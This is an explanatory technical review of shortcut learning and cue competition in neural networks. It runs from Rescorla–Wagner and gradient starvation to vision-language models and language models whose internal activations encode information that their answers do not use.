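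A related experiment shows how easily researchers can misidentify the cue. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time, apparently preferring colour to shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) traced such preferences partly to the colour channel through which an agent detects its goal, which is an arbitrary result of training. Yellow on a screen is a mixture of red and green light, so an agent that detects its goal through the green channel will find the yellow gem but not the red line, while one that uses the red channel can detect both. Agents' choices between a green line and a red line correlated clearly with their choices in the original test.

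### A cue that triggers a tool

Language models trained with reinforcement learning can learn shortcuts for choosing actions. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 500 factual questions, which usually call for a web search, and 500 mathematics problems, which usually call for running code. In each training run, they added irrelevant text to every question of one kind. For example, they added a label that looked like a web index entry to the factual questions.

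After that training, they put the label on school mathematics problems. The model searched the web on 40.1% of them, compared with 0.9% of the same problems without the label. Two other cues that suggested searching raised the search rate by 7.7 to 21.7 percentage points, depending on the cue and the set of problems. The model almost never searched on a mathematics problem without a cue, so it clearly used the type of question to select a tool, but the label sometimes outweighed the question type.

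Cues that suggested programming, which were attached to the mathematics problems, had little or no comparable effect on factual questions. To explain this, Yang and colleagues propose that a cue becomes tied to a tool only if the agent has learned to use the tool well. The model's accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75% during training, but its accuracy on mathematics stayed between 45% and 50%. Their proposal makes sense for learning from reward, since a cue can't gain credit for a tool call that earns no extra reward.

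The model had to master the questions that carried the cue, and the cue's meaning also had to suit the tool. Attaching the programming cues to the factual questions, which the model did learn, raised the search rate on mathematics problems by at most 3.5 points. A label that already suggests searching is probably more available, in Hermann and colleagues' sense, to a pretrained language model.

The role of mastery is still a hypothesis, because Yang and colleagues did not vary it directly and factual and mathematical questions differ in many other ways. They also used one model and trained it once per condition, so the apparent threshold in predictivity is also tentative. The instruction to put the final answer between tags raised the search rate on harder mathematics problems by 11.7 points when 80% of the training examples with that cue were factual questions, but did not raise it at 70%.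 Park and colleagues' readouts changed much more gradually.

A test that scores only final answers can miss this kind of shortcut. The model answered 83.0% of the school problems correctly with the web label and 84.4% without it, despite the extra searches. Ordinary training can miss it too, because it does not penalize a needless search if the answer is right. When Yang and colleagues added a penalty for each tool call that a second language model judged unnecessary, the cues' effect on searching almost disappeared.

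## Cue competition: how error-driven learning leaves a cue unused

Gradient descent changes a network only while its outputs are wrong. Once one cue produces the right outputs, the network has little error left from which to learn about any other cue. By penalizing needless searches, Yang and colleagues gave training an error to correct where there had been none.

### One error, shared by all the cues

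Consider a network with a single layer and one output. Cue i appears in the input with strength xᵢ and has weight wᵢ, and the output is the sum of all the wᵢxᵢ. If the loss is half the squared difference between the output and a target t, gradient descent changes each weight by

Δwᵢ = η × xᵢ × (t − Σ wⱼxⱼ)

where η is the learning rate. The bracket is the remaining error, and it is the same for every cue.

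Suppose that two cues of strength 1 and 0.5 always occur together and the target is 1. Any weights for which w₁ + 0.5w₂ = 1 give zero error, including (1, 0) and (0, 2), so the solution learned depends on the weights' starting values and how they are updated. In error-driven learning, each weight changes in proportion to its cue's strength. If both weights start at zero, w₁ is therefore always twice w₂, and learning stops at weights of 0.8 and 0.4. Multiplying these by the cues' strengths gives contributions to the output of 0.8 and 0.2. If the second cue had been trained alone, its weight would have reached 2 and its contribution 1.

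An extra layer makes the split more uneven. In a two-layer linear network with one hidden unit per cue, the effective weight of a cue is the product of an incoming and an outgoing weight. If the two start equal they stay equal, so the effective weight is a squared parameter, w = u². For small steps, gradient descent then gives

Δwᵢ ≈ 2η × wᵢ × xᵢ × (t − Σ wⱼxⱼ)

Each weight now grows in proportion to its current size, so an early lead compounds. If both effective weights start at 0.01, by the time the error reaches zero the first has grown about 95-fold and the second only about 9.75-fold (the square root of 95). The first then contributes about 0.95 and the second about 0.05. If both start at 0.0001, the contributions are about 0.995 and 0.005.

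| Training | Contribution of the stronger cue | Contribution of the weaker cue |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker cue alone | – | 1 |
| Both together, one layer, from zero | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Both together, squared parameters, from 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Stronger cue trained to 1 first, then both together, one layer | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, the error is already zero when the weaker cue first appears, so that cue's weight never changes. The order of learning can matter as much as cue strength. If a vision-language model first learned to answer from text, the same effect would slow its learning from images.

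### The same rule in animal learning

Psychologists arrived at this rule by studying conditioning. In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed that, when several cues precede an outcome such as food or a shock, the strength V of each cue's association with the outcome changes by

ΔVᵢ = αᵢ × β × (λ − ΣV)

Here αᵢ is the cue's salience, β is a learning rate that depends on the outcome, and λ is the maximum association the outcome can support. The network's rule takes the same form if Vᵢ is the cue's contribution wᵢxᵢ and λ is the target. Multiplying both sides of the network's rule by xᵢ gives ΔVᵢ = η × xᵢ² × (λ − ΣV), so the cue's squared strength corresponds to its salience.

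The first three rows of the table describe overshadowing, in which an animal learns less about a cue because a more salient one accompanies it. The last row describes blocking, which Leon Kamin described in 1969. His rats first learned that a noise predicted a shock. When the same shock then followed the noise and a light together, they learned little about the light. Researchers who study animal navigation have since asked whether the shape of a room competes with landmarks in the same way.

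*Connectionism and Classical Conditioning* (Dawson, 2008) examines the formal equivalence between the Rescorla–Wagner model and the perceptron, an early single-layer network. The two can still predict different outcomes for some conditioning experiments, which Dawson attributes to differences between the algorithms. Their shared learning rule explains how blocking could arise, but it doesn't guarantee that a network and a rat will behave alike in every experiment.

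The Rescorla–Wagner rule is also only about associations. A rat may see the light perfectly well and still learn nothing about what it predicts.

### Cues that disagree bring the error back

All of this depends on the cues being redundant. In the cow and camel example, suppose the target is +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel. The ground cue is +1 for grass and −1 for sand, and the shape cue is +0.5 for a cow and −0.5 for a camel. After training on cows on grass and camels on sand, the weights are 0.8 for ground and 0.4 for shape. A cow on sand now gives an output of −0.8 + 0.2 = −0.6, so the error is 1.6. One training step on this picture changes the ground weight by −1.6η and the shape weight by +0.8η.

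If shape is always right and the ground is sometimes wrong, the only weights that give zero error are 0 for the ground and 2 for shape. A linear model will reach these weights if it is trained for long enough, however rare the mismatched pictures are. But this correction is about 31 times as slow as the first phase of learning if 5% of the pictures are mismatched, and about 156 times as slow if 1% are. Someone who stops training when the loss looks flat may stop before the correction is complete.

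When neither cue is perfect, the model converges on the statistically best weights for its training data. Suppose the ground is right 95% of the time, shape is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The best contributions are then about 0.67 for the ground and 0.32 for shape. A weaker cue gets a larger weight, so a cue's availability no longer affects its contribution once a linear model has converged, provided the cues disagree often enough in the data to settle the weights.

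### Gradient starvation

Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy loss, which keeps pushing the score for the correct label higher instead of towards a fixed target. With two classes, the error signal from an example whose correct label has score s is 1/(1 + eˢ). The signal falls from 0.5 at the start, when s is 0, to 0.047 when s is 3 and 0.007 when s is 5. It never reaches zero, but an example that the network already classifies correctly and confidently has almost no further effect on the weights.

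*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for a case in which one feature appears in every example of a class and another in only some. The frequent feature receives most of the gradient, and the network learns the rarer one slowly. In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) defined feature i as starving feature j if making i stronger reduces the trained network's response to j. They proved that this happens when two features of unequal strength overlap slightly in the examples, for a network that behaves linearly in its parameters and is trained on two classes with cross-entropy and weight decay (a penalty on large weights).

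Cross-entropy produces this kind of starvation because it makes separate patterns compete. Squared error would not, because a linearised network trained with it learns each of its kernel's patterns independently. The two cues in the worked example compete under squared error only because they always occur together and so belong to a single pattern.

Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two crescent-shaped clouds of points. When the clouds interlocked, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. Shifting the clouds slightly, so that a straight line could just separate them, was enough to make the network use only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, weight decay and a different optimiser did not restore the curved boundary.

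Their remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces weight decay with a penalty on the squared output scores. They tested it on coloured digits, which the model had to classify as 0–4 or 5–9. Colour matched the label 80 to 90% of the time in training but only 10% in the test, and random label errors limited accuracy from digit shape alone to 75%. Test accuracy was 23.7% with ordinary training and 68.4% with spectral decoupling, although the researchers had used the test conditions to tune every method.

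The improved network still used colour. When the pictures contained colour but no digit, both networks followed the colour and scored 9.4%. The ordinary network was almost certain of these answers, and the improved network was much less certain. With its confidence in colour held down, the improved network had also learned shape, which usually determined its answer when both cues were present.

However, Lim and colleagues showed that a shortcut can still dominate a linear network's decisions when such a penalty limits the scores. In the simple case of perfectly redundant cues, a penalty on the output depends only on the sum of the cues' contributions, so it doesn't change how that sum is split between them.

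### Simplicity bias

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured how one-sided the competition can become. They defined a cue's simplicity by how many straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes using only that cue. Their simplest cue needed one piece. Harder cues placed the two classes in five or seven alternating bands, which take four or six pieces.

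In one experiment, networks were trained on data with one simple cue and many harder ones, each sufficient to predict the label perfectly. The researchers then scrambled cues by replacing a cue's value in each example with its value from another example chosen at random. Scrambling the simple cue reduced accuracy to chance. Scrambling all the harder cues together did not affect accuracy, and the scores behind the networks' answers stayed essentially the same. This held even with 249 harder cues.

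The result also held for pictures with a handwritten digit stacked on top of a photograph, where a 0 always came with a car and a 1 with a truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, although one of them could tell cars from trucks 95.4% of the time when trained on the photographs alone.

Redundancy explains these results but not those of a further experiment, in which the simple cue was right only 95% of the time and every seven-band cue was always right. Networks trained without the simple cue reached 100% accuracy. Networks trained with it scored about 95% on new data and fell to chance when the researchers scrambled that cue. The simple cue's mistakes should have restored the error signal. However, these networks scored 98.4 to 99.9% on their training data, so they had probably memorised most of the exceptions, which removes the remaining error as effectively as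 learning a better cue does.

Shah and colleagues also proved a version of the effect for a network with one hidden layer, trained on data with a simple cue and a three-band cue. The proof uses hinge loss, which is zero for any example that the network classifies correctly by a wide enough margin. The weights on the simple cue grow until the loss reaches zero, while those on the three-band cue stay close to their random starting values. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, later defined the bias more generally, counting a cue as simple if it depends on only a few weighted sums of the inputs.

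### Later tests: exceptions, data and architecture

Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the stacked-picture experiment and varied how often the digit matched the label. When it always matched, the network got none of the pictures right in the worst mismatched group. When it matched 99% or 95% of the time, the network learned the photograph well. A few exceptions were enough here, unlike in the seven-band experiment. The difference may be due to how hard the second cue is to learn compared with memorising the exceptions. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that even the original task, with no exceptions, has solutions that attend to the photograph. The study found them by treating the top-ranked components of a spectral analysis as the important features.

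Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* that the amount of data should matter too. They apply description length to the network itself, counting the bits needed to describe a rule and to correct its mistakes. A rule that is right 95% of the time needs about 0.29 bits of corrections per label. If a perfect rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe, it gives the shorter total description after about 3,500 examples. In their semi-synthetic tests, networks changed features in the order this account predicts. The account also implies that more data will never help if the shortcut is right on every example, because the simple rule then needs no corrections.

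Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, found that architecture complicates this. The cues were parities. The network had to work out whether a hidden half of a string of bits contained an odd number of ones, which becomes harder as the string gets longer. Plain fully connected networks got steadily better at the harder parities with more data. Transformers handled noisy cues better but did poorly on complex ones, even with large amounts of data and training. With a fixed number of training steps, more distinct examples could lower a transformer's accuracy, because it learned more slowly from them. The comparison isn't clean, because the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters at the same width setting and used different learning rates and regularisation.

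### Why the losing cue stays encoded

Cue competition explains why a cue has little weight in a readout, but not yet why the cue can still be decoded with a probe from the layers below.

A probe can often find the cue even before training, which partly explains why it can find the cue afterward. In Shah and colleagues' proof, the weights on the losing cue stay close to their random initial values. These weights are small but not zero, so a probe can recover the cue by multiplying its weak signal by a large weight. Many experiments use pretrained networks, which start with much more information about the cue. A network trained to classify ImageNet photographs already distinguishes many birds before it sees any Waterbirds images.

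A network can also keep encoding a cue because another output depends on it. Suppose a network has to name the animal and also report whether it has horns. The name may come to depend entirely on the ground, but errors in reporting horns will keep training the hidden units that respond to the animal's head. In a model with thousands of possible outputs, such as a language model, many outputs can train the model to encode a cue that it doesn't use for one particular answer.

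Training also does little to erase a losing cue from a network. If the cue agrees with the label, reducing its weight does not lower the error, and once the error is close to zero, error correction barely changes any weight. Weight decay continues to shrink weights, but slowly. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay coefficient of 0.001, plain gradient descent shrinks a weight that receives no other updates by about 10% in 100,000 steps.

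Training can in principle erase a cue more thoroughly. Very long training can produce neural collapse, in which all the training examples of a class end up with nearly the same activations in the last layer before the readout, so whatever distinguishes them is lost. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, looked for this on two image and two text tasks. They found no strong evidence of it within the usual training time, and the activations had still not collapsed after more than three times as long. But Hermann and Lampinen's networks did partly lose cues during training, so the tendency to erase them is not always negligible.

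### Retraining only the readout

If the losing cue is still encoded, a new readout should be able to use it. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with their method, deep feature reweighting. They trained a network in the ordinary way, froze everything except the readout, and replaced the readout with a new linear one. They fitted the new readout on a small set of held-out examples in which every combination of label and shortcut was equally common. To use more of the data, they repeated the fit on ten random balanced subsets and averaged the weights.

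In the worked example, using the balanced set corresponds to adding cows on sand. The cues conflict in half of its examples, so the error signal returns to full strength. Because the readout is linear, training can find the best weights for the features the frozen layers provide.

| Task | Shortcut | Worst group, before → after | Average, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or landbird | Background | 74.9% → 92.9% | 98.1% → 94.2% |
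| Blond hair or not | Gender | 46.9% → 88.3% | 95.3% → 91.3% |
| Relation between two sentences | Negation words | 65.9% → 74.7% | 82.8% → 82.1% |
| Toxic comment or not | Mention of a social group | 55.6% → 70.1% | 92.1% → 87.2% |

The averages fall because they weight each group by its share of the training data, where the shortcut usually works. Worst-group results are close to those of group DRO, a method that trains the whole network using group labels, and are higher on two of the four tasks.

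The stacked pictures give the clearest case of a cue that the network encodes but does not use. When the top digit always matched the label, the network scored 0% on the worst mismatched group. But a new readout on the same activations recovered the lower half with high accuracy when it showed another digit or an item of clothing. Kirichenko and colleagues also ran a baseline to check that the network had learned something non-trivial about the lower half. In the hardest version, where the lower half was a photograph of a car or truck, the new readout was much less accurate, so the network had mostly failed to encode the losing cue.

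Retraining the readout also partly reduced an ImageNet network's preference for texture. Its shape bias rose from 21.4% to 34.0% when the researchers retrained the readout on pictures with randomised textures. A network trained on such pictures from the start reached 81.4%. Much of that difference must come from what the earlier layers learn.

### What the readout cannot repair

Hill and colleagues found that refitting the readout clearly beat ordinary training only when the held-out examples were better balanced than the training set. They varied the ratio of mismatched to matched examples in both sets, from 1 in 20 to equal numbers. They were testing reports that refitting helps even when the two sets are equally unbalanced, which would mean that the benefit couldn't come from restoring conflict between the cues. Two methods that seemed to work without group labels balanced the groups indirectly,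 for instance by giving more weight to examples that the first network got wrong. Correcting the readout therefore requires knowing the shortcut or finding a good proxy for that knowledge.

The frozen activations also limit how much refitting the readout can help. In *Deep Attention Reweighting*, Chew and Wang (2026) trained networks on pictures that stacked a digit and a photograph, where the photograph determined the label and the digit was a shortcut. They replaced each half with one from another example and measured how far the output moved. In the ordinary network, replacing the photograph accounted for 69.9% of the combined effect. Refitting the readout raised this to 81.6%, well below the 95.6% in a network for which the digits had never been informative.

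Chew and Wang trace the shortfall to the averaging that many convolutional networks perform just before the readout. Each of the network's last feature detectors responds at many positions in the picture, and the network averages these responses into one number. Chew and Wang found that the same detector often responds to the digit in one place and to the photograph in another. The average mixes the two, so the readout can't reduce the digit's influence without also reducing the photograph's.

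They replaced the average with a small attention module that learns how much weight to give each position, and trained it with the readout on the balanced set. The photograph's share rose to 95.2%. Retraining the last convolutional layer with the readout adjusted more parameters but reached only 85.7%, so extra capacity alone does not explain the gain. When the two cues occupied exactly the same place, as with coloured digits, the module was no better than a new readout.

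The improvement in accuracy was smaller. On the stacked pictures, accuracy on mismatched examples was 67.5% after ordinary training, 75.6% with a new readout and 79.0% with the attention module. On Waterbirds, it was 67.4%, 73.3% and 74.6%. These networks started from random weights, without ImageNet pretraining. Chew and Wang acknowledge that the quality of the frozen layers limits what any later correction can do.

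## Language and vision-language models: evidence that does not reach the answer

In the classifiers that Kirichenko and colleagues repaired, the retrained readout was the only layer between the encoded cue and the answer. A vision-language model, which answers written questions about pictures, has dozens of layers between the two, so evidence can be lost in more places.

### How a picture reaches the answer

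Most vision-language models have three parts. The vision encoder, usually a vision transformer, turns each patch of the picture into a list of numbers. The connector, often a single linear layer, converts these lists into the form the language model uses for words. The decoder, a language model, takes the converted patches and the words of the question as one sequence and produces the answer token by token.

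Inside the decoder, information moves between positions only through attention. Each position has a key, which determines how much attention it gets, and a value, which is the information it passes on. A position can draw only on earlier positions, and the picture usually comes before the question, so the patches' keys and values do not depend on the question. The model's answer starts from the last position of the prompt. Evidence in a patch therefore affects the answer only if attention carries it to that position, directly or through the words in between, and the remaining layers give it enough weight.

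Suppose a user shows the model an image of an ostrich edited to have three legs and asks how many legs it has. The model might answer "two" for several reasons. The encoder might miss the extra leg, or the connector might lose that information. The decoder might represent the extra leg at the right image patch but never move that information to the last position, where it generates the answer. Or the information might reach the last position but be outweighed by the usual association between birds and two legs.

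*Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (Liu, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) compared several of these stages, mainly in LLaVA-OneVision 7B. On a test of finding the part of a picture that shows a named object, the original encoder, before its joint training with the language model, scored 59.1, the connector's output scored 51.1, and the best values inside the decoder scored 54.6. On a test of matching points between two pictures, the encoder scored 41.6, the connector's output 36.9, and the decoder values 46.1. So joint training made some visual information harder to extract, and the decoder made up for this on some tasks but not others.

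They then used both the whole model and the values to answer the same questions. In one task, the model had to choose which of two pictures had the same art style as a third. To get an answer from the values, they averaged them for each picture and chose the option whose average was more similar to the third picture's.

| Task | Chance | Model correct | Values correct | Values correct, model wrong |
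|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art style | 50% | 53.8% | 81.1% | 33.3% |
| Visual similarity | 50% | 79.3% | 91.1% | 18.5% |
| Matching points | 25% | 36.0% | 41.0% | 7.5% |

The model was barely better than chance at art style. The values were correct and the model wrong on 33.3% of the questions, close to the 37.5% expected if its answers were unrelated to the values. But the researchers supplied the step that compared the pictures. The model may encode the style of each picture and have no procedure for comparing them, which is a different fault from ignoring a result it has already computed.

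Liu and colleagues note that their results agree with *Hidden in plain sight* (Stephanie Fu and colleagues, 2025), which also found that vision-language models can do worse than visual encoders and underuse their visual information.

Some of the loss comes from the order of the input, since the image patches can't use information from a question that comes after them. When Liu and colleagues put a short description of the setting before the picture, the score for labelling the parts of night-time motorway scenes from the values rose from 63.4 to 68.2. With irrelevant text in the same place, the score was 63.2.

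### The ostrich with three legs

The ostrich comes from VLMBias, a dataset that pairs ordinary pictures with edited ones. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and Wang, 2026) used 197 of these pairs, in which the edit changes the correct count. Qwen2.5-VL-3B counted correctly in 138 of the ordinary pictures and 6 of the edited ones. For 131 of the 138 ordinary pictures it got right, it gave the same answer for the edited version.

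Nonlinear probes, one at each layer of the decoder, were trained to predict the correct count, from 1 to 9, from the activations at the last position of the prompt. Among the edited pictures for which the model gave the familiar count, a probe at some middle layer gave the true count a probability above one half in 49.8% of cases for the 3B model and 62.5% for the 7B model. These figures include only layers where the probe was more than 90% accurate on held-out data. Later layers increasingly favoured the familiar count. A probe might get the true count indirectly, for example by detecting that a bird looks edited and choosing the count that usually goes with such an edit. Even so, the activations would contain information that could have improved the answer.

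Zhou and colleagues then tested which activations affect the answer. They ran the 3B model on the ordinary picture and replaced the activations at the last position with those from the edited picture, one layer at a time. They measured how much this changed the score for the edited picture's true count relative to that for the familiar count. The change was 0.067 when they replaced the input to layer 27, 0.227 when they replaced the activations just after that layer's attention step, and 0.301 when they replaced activations in the last layers.

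The swap experiment shows roughly when the picture's evidence reaches the last position, but not whether the model gives it enough weight. Early swaps could fail even if the model uses what the probes find in the middle layers, because the swap changes only the last position, and attention in layer 27 can read two legs again from the patches of the ordinary ostrich. Early swaps also failed in Huang and Chang's transformer, which counted perfectly.

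The final figure, 0.301, is more informative about the weight given to the extra leg. It is the average effect of the edit itself, because once the swap includes everything the last position has computed, the output is the same as for the edited picture. The extra leg moves the scores in the right direction, but usually too little to change the answer. On this evidence, what Zhou and colleagues call visual ignorance is mostly underuse of a cue that competes with a strong expectation.

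In all three models tested, including LLaVA-v1.6-7B, changes in the probes' readings were strongly related to changes in the output only in later layers. The swaps were run only in the 3B model.

### Blurred pictures and unchanged answers

Zhou and colleagues also blurred the pictures from twelve benchmarks in seven steps, until object outlines were unrecognisable. On average, 32.2% of Qwen2.5-VL-3B's answers stayed the same at every step, as did 28.7% of the 7B model's and 48.1% of LLaVA's.

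On RePOPE, a benchmark of questions about whether an object is in the picture, accuracy fell from 92.7% to 56.8% under the strongest blur. But about half of the answers never changed, and 93.3% of those were correct. Zhou and colleagues conclude that benchmarks reward answers that don't depend on the detail that blurring removes.

A model that uses the picture could produce almost the same numbers. Suppose half of the correct answers are "no", and the model answers 93% of the questions correctly when it can see the picture clearly. If it answers "no" whenever it can't see anything, about half of its answers will stay the same, about 93% of those will be correct, and its overall accuracy will drop to about 50%. The unchanged answers would be the ones that were already "no", so they would not show that the model had ignored the clear picture.

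Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, blurred only the part of each picture that the question asked about. For "Is there a spoon in the image?", for example, software located the spoon and blurred that region. Zhang then measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed, and called a question insensitive if the change was below a small threshold (a KL divergence of 0.05). Across six models and three benchmarks, 40% to 97% of the questions were insensitive. In a test with Qwen3-VL-8B, blurring the relevant region left 41.5% of questions below the threshold, while blurring the whole picture left only 6%.

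Zhang next used 83 questions that were insensitive for Qwen3-VL-8B. A linear probe on each model's encoder distinguished blurred pictures from clear ones with 0.72 to 0.79 accuracy, but each model's most likely next token changed on only 2% to 11% of the same questions. Zhang subtracted the second figure from the first and reported a gap of 0.66 to 0.71 between encoder and output.

That subtraction exaggerates the loss, because a probe that detected nothing would still score 0.5. An encoder that kept no information about the blur would therefore have produced a gap of about 0.4 to 0.5. Zhang also chose questions on which one model's output barely changed, so the small changes in that model's answers follow from the selection. The other five models are only somewhat more informative, because insensitivity was correlated across models.

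Another problem is that the probe detects blur, which is not the answer to any of the questions. The answer should stay the same if a spoon is still recognisable after blurring, or if the rest of the picture settles the question. On POPE, which also asks about objects in pictures, Qwen3-VL-8B was wrong on 10.5% of the least sensitive fifth of questions and none of the most sensitive fifth. On MMVP, which tests basic visual distinctions, the least sensitive questions had a lower error rate than the most sensitive, at 15% against 25%.

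Zhang takes the agreement between models as a sign that shared pretraining methods lead them to ignore the same pictures. But every model received the same blurred regions, and some of those regions may have mattered little. The probe results support this alternative, since the probes detected the blur less well on insensitive questions than on sensitive ones, where their accuracy was 0.86 to 0.91.

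### Robots that follow the camera angle

Vision-language-action models turn pictures and written instructions into robot movements. In Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), *When Listening Becomes Easier*, such models follow the picture over the text, rather than the reverse. The researchers trained several models on two simulated tasks, each filmed from a different camera angle. In training, the instruction and the angle always matched, so either was enough to identify the task. In the test, the researchers paired the instruction for one task with the camera angle of the other.

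π0, one of the larger models, attempted the task that matched the camera angle in 99% of these tests and never completed the instructed one. SmolVLA never followed the angle, although it completed the instructed task only 10% of the time. The training data were the same, so the difference came from the models and their earlier training. Replacing the vision-language model inside SmolVLA with Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which had the best average benchmark results of those tested, gave a policy that often followed the camera.

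To trace the cause, the researchers blocked attention from the action positions to one kind of input at a time. Pictures moved the action activations towards the camera's task in early layers of all three models they examined. In SmolVLA, later layers used the instruction to move the activations back. In the models that followed the camera, this correction was weak or in the wrong direction.

Task scrubbing, the proposed remedy, trains an extra classifier to identify the task from the visual activations, while training the visual part of the model to make that classifier fail. Because the visual signal keeps changing, the instruction becomes a more reliable cue. With task scrubbing, π0 stopped following the camera. Its success rate rose from 0% to 48% on the mismatched tests and stayed at about 70% on the matched tests.

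After task scrubbing, new linear probes could still recover the task from the visual activations. The network therefore still encoded the cue that had controlled the robot, but apparently no longer used it to choose the task. This is unusually direct evidence that training can change whether a model uses a cue without erasing the encoding. The method's reliability is less clear. A related model, π0.5, still followed the camera about 90% of the time after one of three training runs. The researchers also chose the strength of the extra training partly by its results on mismatched tests, which someone facing an unknown shortcut could not do.

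### A model that always answers "yes"

Work on text-only models often starts from the finding that hidden activations predict the right answer better than the model's reply does. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, report that Orgad and colleagues (2025) found that models sometimes encode a correct answer while writing a wrong one. Gekhman and colleagues (2025) scored candidate answers to factual questions from hidden activations and from the model's token probabilities, and found that the activations did better by a relative 40%. For example, a score of 50 from the probabilities would correspond to 70 from the activations.

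Villuri and colleagues looked for where such information gets lost. They gave Qwen3-0.6B a set of premises and a conclusion and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and each of the others differed from a valid one by a single edit, such as an added "not". The model answered "yes" every time, so its accuracy was 50%. A linear probe, tested on forms of argument it had not been trained on, separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964.

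The model chooses its answer by comparing its scores for "yes" and "no". The difference between these scores, called the margin, ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.887. This suggests that the model does not simply encode the cue and ignore it, as it first appears to.

A model's margins can separate valid from invalid conclusions even when it answers "yes" to all of them. Suppose three valid conclusions have margins of 4, 5 and 6, and three invalid ones have margins of 1, 2 and 3. The model answers "yes" whenever the margin is above 0, so it answers "yes" to all six. With a threshold of 3.5, it would get all six right. For Qwen3-0.6B, the average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above the actual threshold, so even the lowest margins gave "yes".

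Villuri and colleagues fitted a single new threshold on 29 forms of argument and tested it on the thirtieth, repeating this for each form. Accuracy rose from 50.0% to 81.0%. Setting the threshold at the median margin worked equally well and required knowing only that half of the conclusions were valid. Adding four worked examples to the prompt raised accuracy to about the same level, mainly by shifting the margins. The average margin fell almost exactly to the threshold, while AUROC hardly changed, from 0.880 to 0.893.

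A probe, the margin and the answer together can distinguish several faults that look the same from outside.

| Fault | Probe separates the cases | Margin separates the cases | Moving the threshold helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badly placed threshold | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Encoded but unused | Yes | No | No |
| Not detectably encoded | No | No | No |

Most of the information in the always-"yes" model belongs in the top row. The difference between the probe's AUROC and the margin's was 0.076 in the 0.6B model, 0.010 in the 4B model and 0.008 in the 8B model. Whether the 0.6B model "uses" validity depends on whether its output means its words, which don't depend on validity, or its scores, which do.

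The scores may depend on something other than validity in the strict sense, however. A probe without the premises still reached 0.817, so many invalid conclusions must have sounded implausible on their own. When the edit swapped two roles in a sentence, which leaves it about as plausible as before, that probe fell to 0.592, while the probe with the premises reached 0.915. The model therefore encodes something about whether the premises support the conclusion, but the overall figures overstate how much.

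A threshold doesn't explain every failure. When the 4B model had to answer "A" or "B" instead of "yes" or "no", the margin's AUROC fell to 0.03 with one ordering of the options. The scores then separated the cases almost perfectly but in the wrong direction, which no threshold can correct. The 8B model had a different problem, which was that 113 of its 1,200 free replies contained neither "yes" nor "no". This mostly explains why it was right 84.8% of the time when it could write freely and 94.3% when it had to choose between the two words.

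Villuri and colleagues also criticise studies that probe models while they write longer answers. In their own version of that test, ten visible properties of the text, such as length and format, predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.870, against 0.856 for hidden activations. A probe's success therefore needs to be compared with how well a reader could predict correctness from the answer itself. The result doesn't show that Orgad and colleagues were wrong, because small models writing logical conclusions may fail in more visible ways than other models answering other questions.

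### Ninety-eight against forty-five

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested whether Qwen 2.5 7B recognises medical emergencies in 400 short cases, 144 of which contained a hazard. The model detected 65 of the hazards (45.1%) and correctly identified 84.4% of the harmless cases. A linear probe on its activations separated the two kinds of case with an AUROC of 98.2%. Basu and colleagues report a gap of 53 percentage points between the information in the model's activations and its answers.

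The two figures are on different scales, so their difference doesn't measure how much information is lost. AUROC describes a ranking, independent of any threshold, while a detection rate describes the decisions at one threshold. For example, if the always-"yes" model's "yes" had meant "hazard", it would have detected 100% of the hazards with a margin AUROC of 88.7%, and the subtraction would have given a negative gap.

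A fairer comparison would use the probe's detection rate at the model's false-alarm rate, 15.6%. If the probe's scores for hazardous and harmless cases follow normal curves of equal width, an AUROC of 98.2% corresponds to a detection rate of about 97% at that rate of false alarms. The gap may therefore be about as large as Basu and colleagues say, but this estimate depends on that assumption about the scores.

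A more serious doubt is that writing style may account for part of the probe's success. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real messages from patients. A probe that detected only who wrote each case would reach an AUROC of about 83%. The real probe did much better, so it must have detected something else as well, but it already scored 95.4% at layer 3, where activations usually stay close to the wording.

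The model's measured detection rate may also be too low, because Basu and colleagues classified its free replies by searching for emergency words from a fixed list. A reply that recognised the danger using different words would count as a miss.

*Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (Park, Pyun and Jo, 2026) avoids the problem of scale by comparing a linear probe's accuracy with that of the model's own choices.

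| Benchmark | Qwen 2.5 7B, model | Probe's advantage | Llama 3.1 8B, model | Probe's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 58.8% | +21.3 | 56.7% | +19.6 |
| BBQ-Age (age stereotypes) | 83.2% | +9.3 | 59.9% | +29.3 |
| GSM8k (school mathematics) | 47.8% | +2.5 | 32.6% | +4.1 |
| MMLU STEM (science and mathematics) | 65.2% | +0.2 | 54.7% | +0.2 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 90.9% | 0.0 | 85.0% | +0.2 |

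The gap is large on some benchmarks and almost absent on others. The probes gained almost nothing on ordinary tests of knowledge, where unused knowledge should also appear if it were a general feature of these models.

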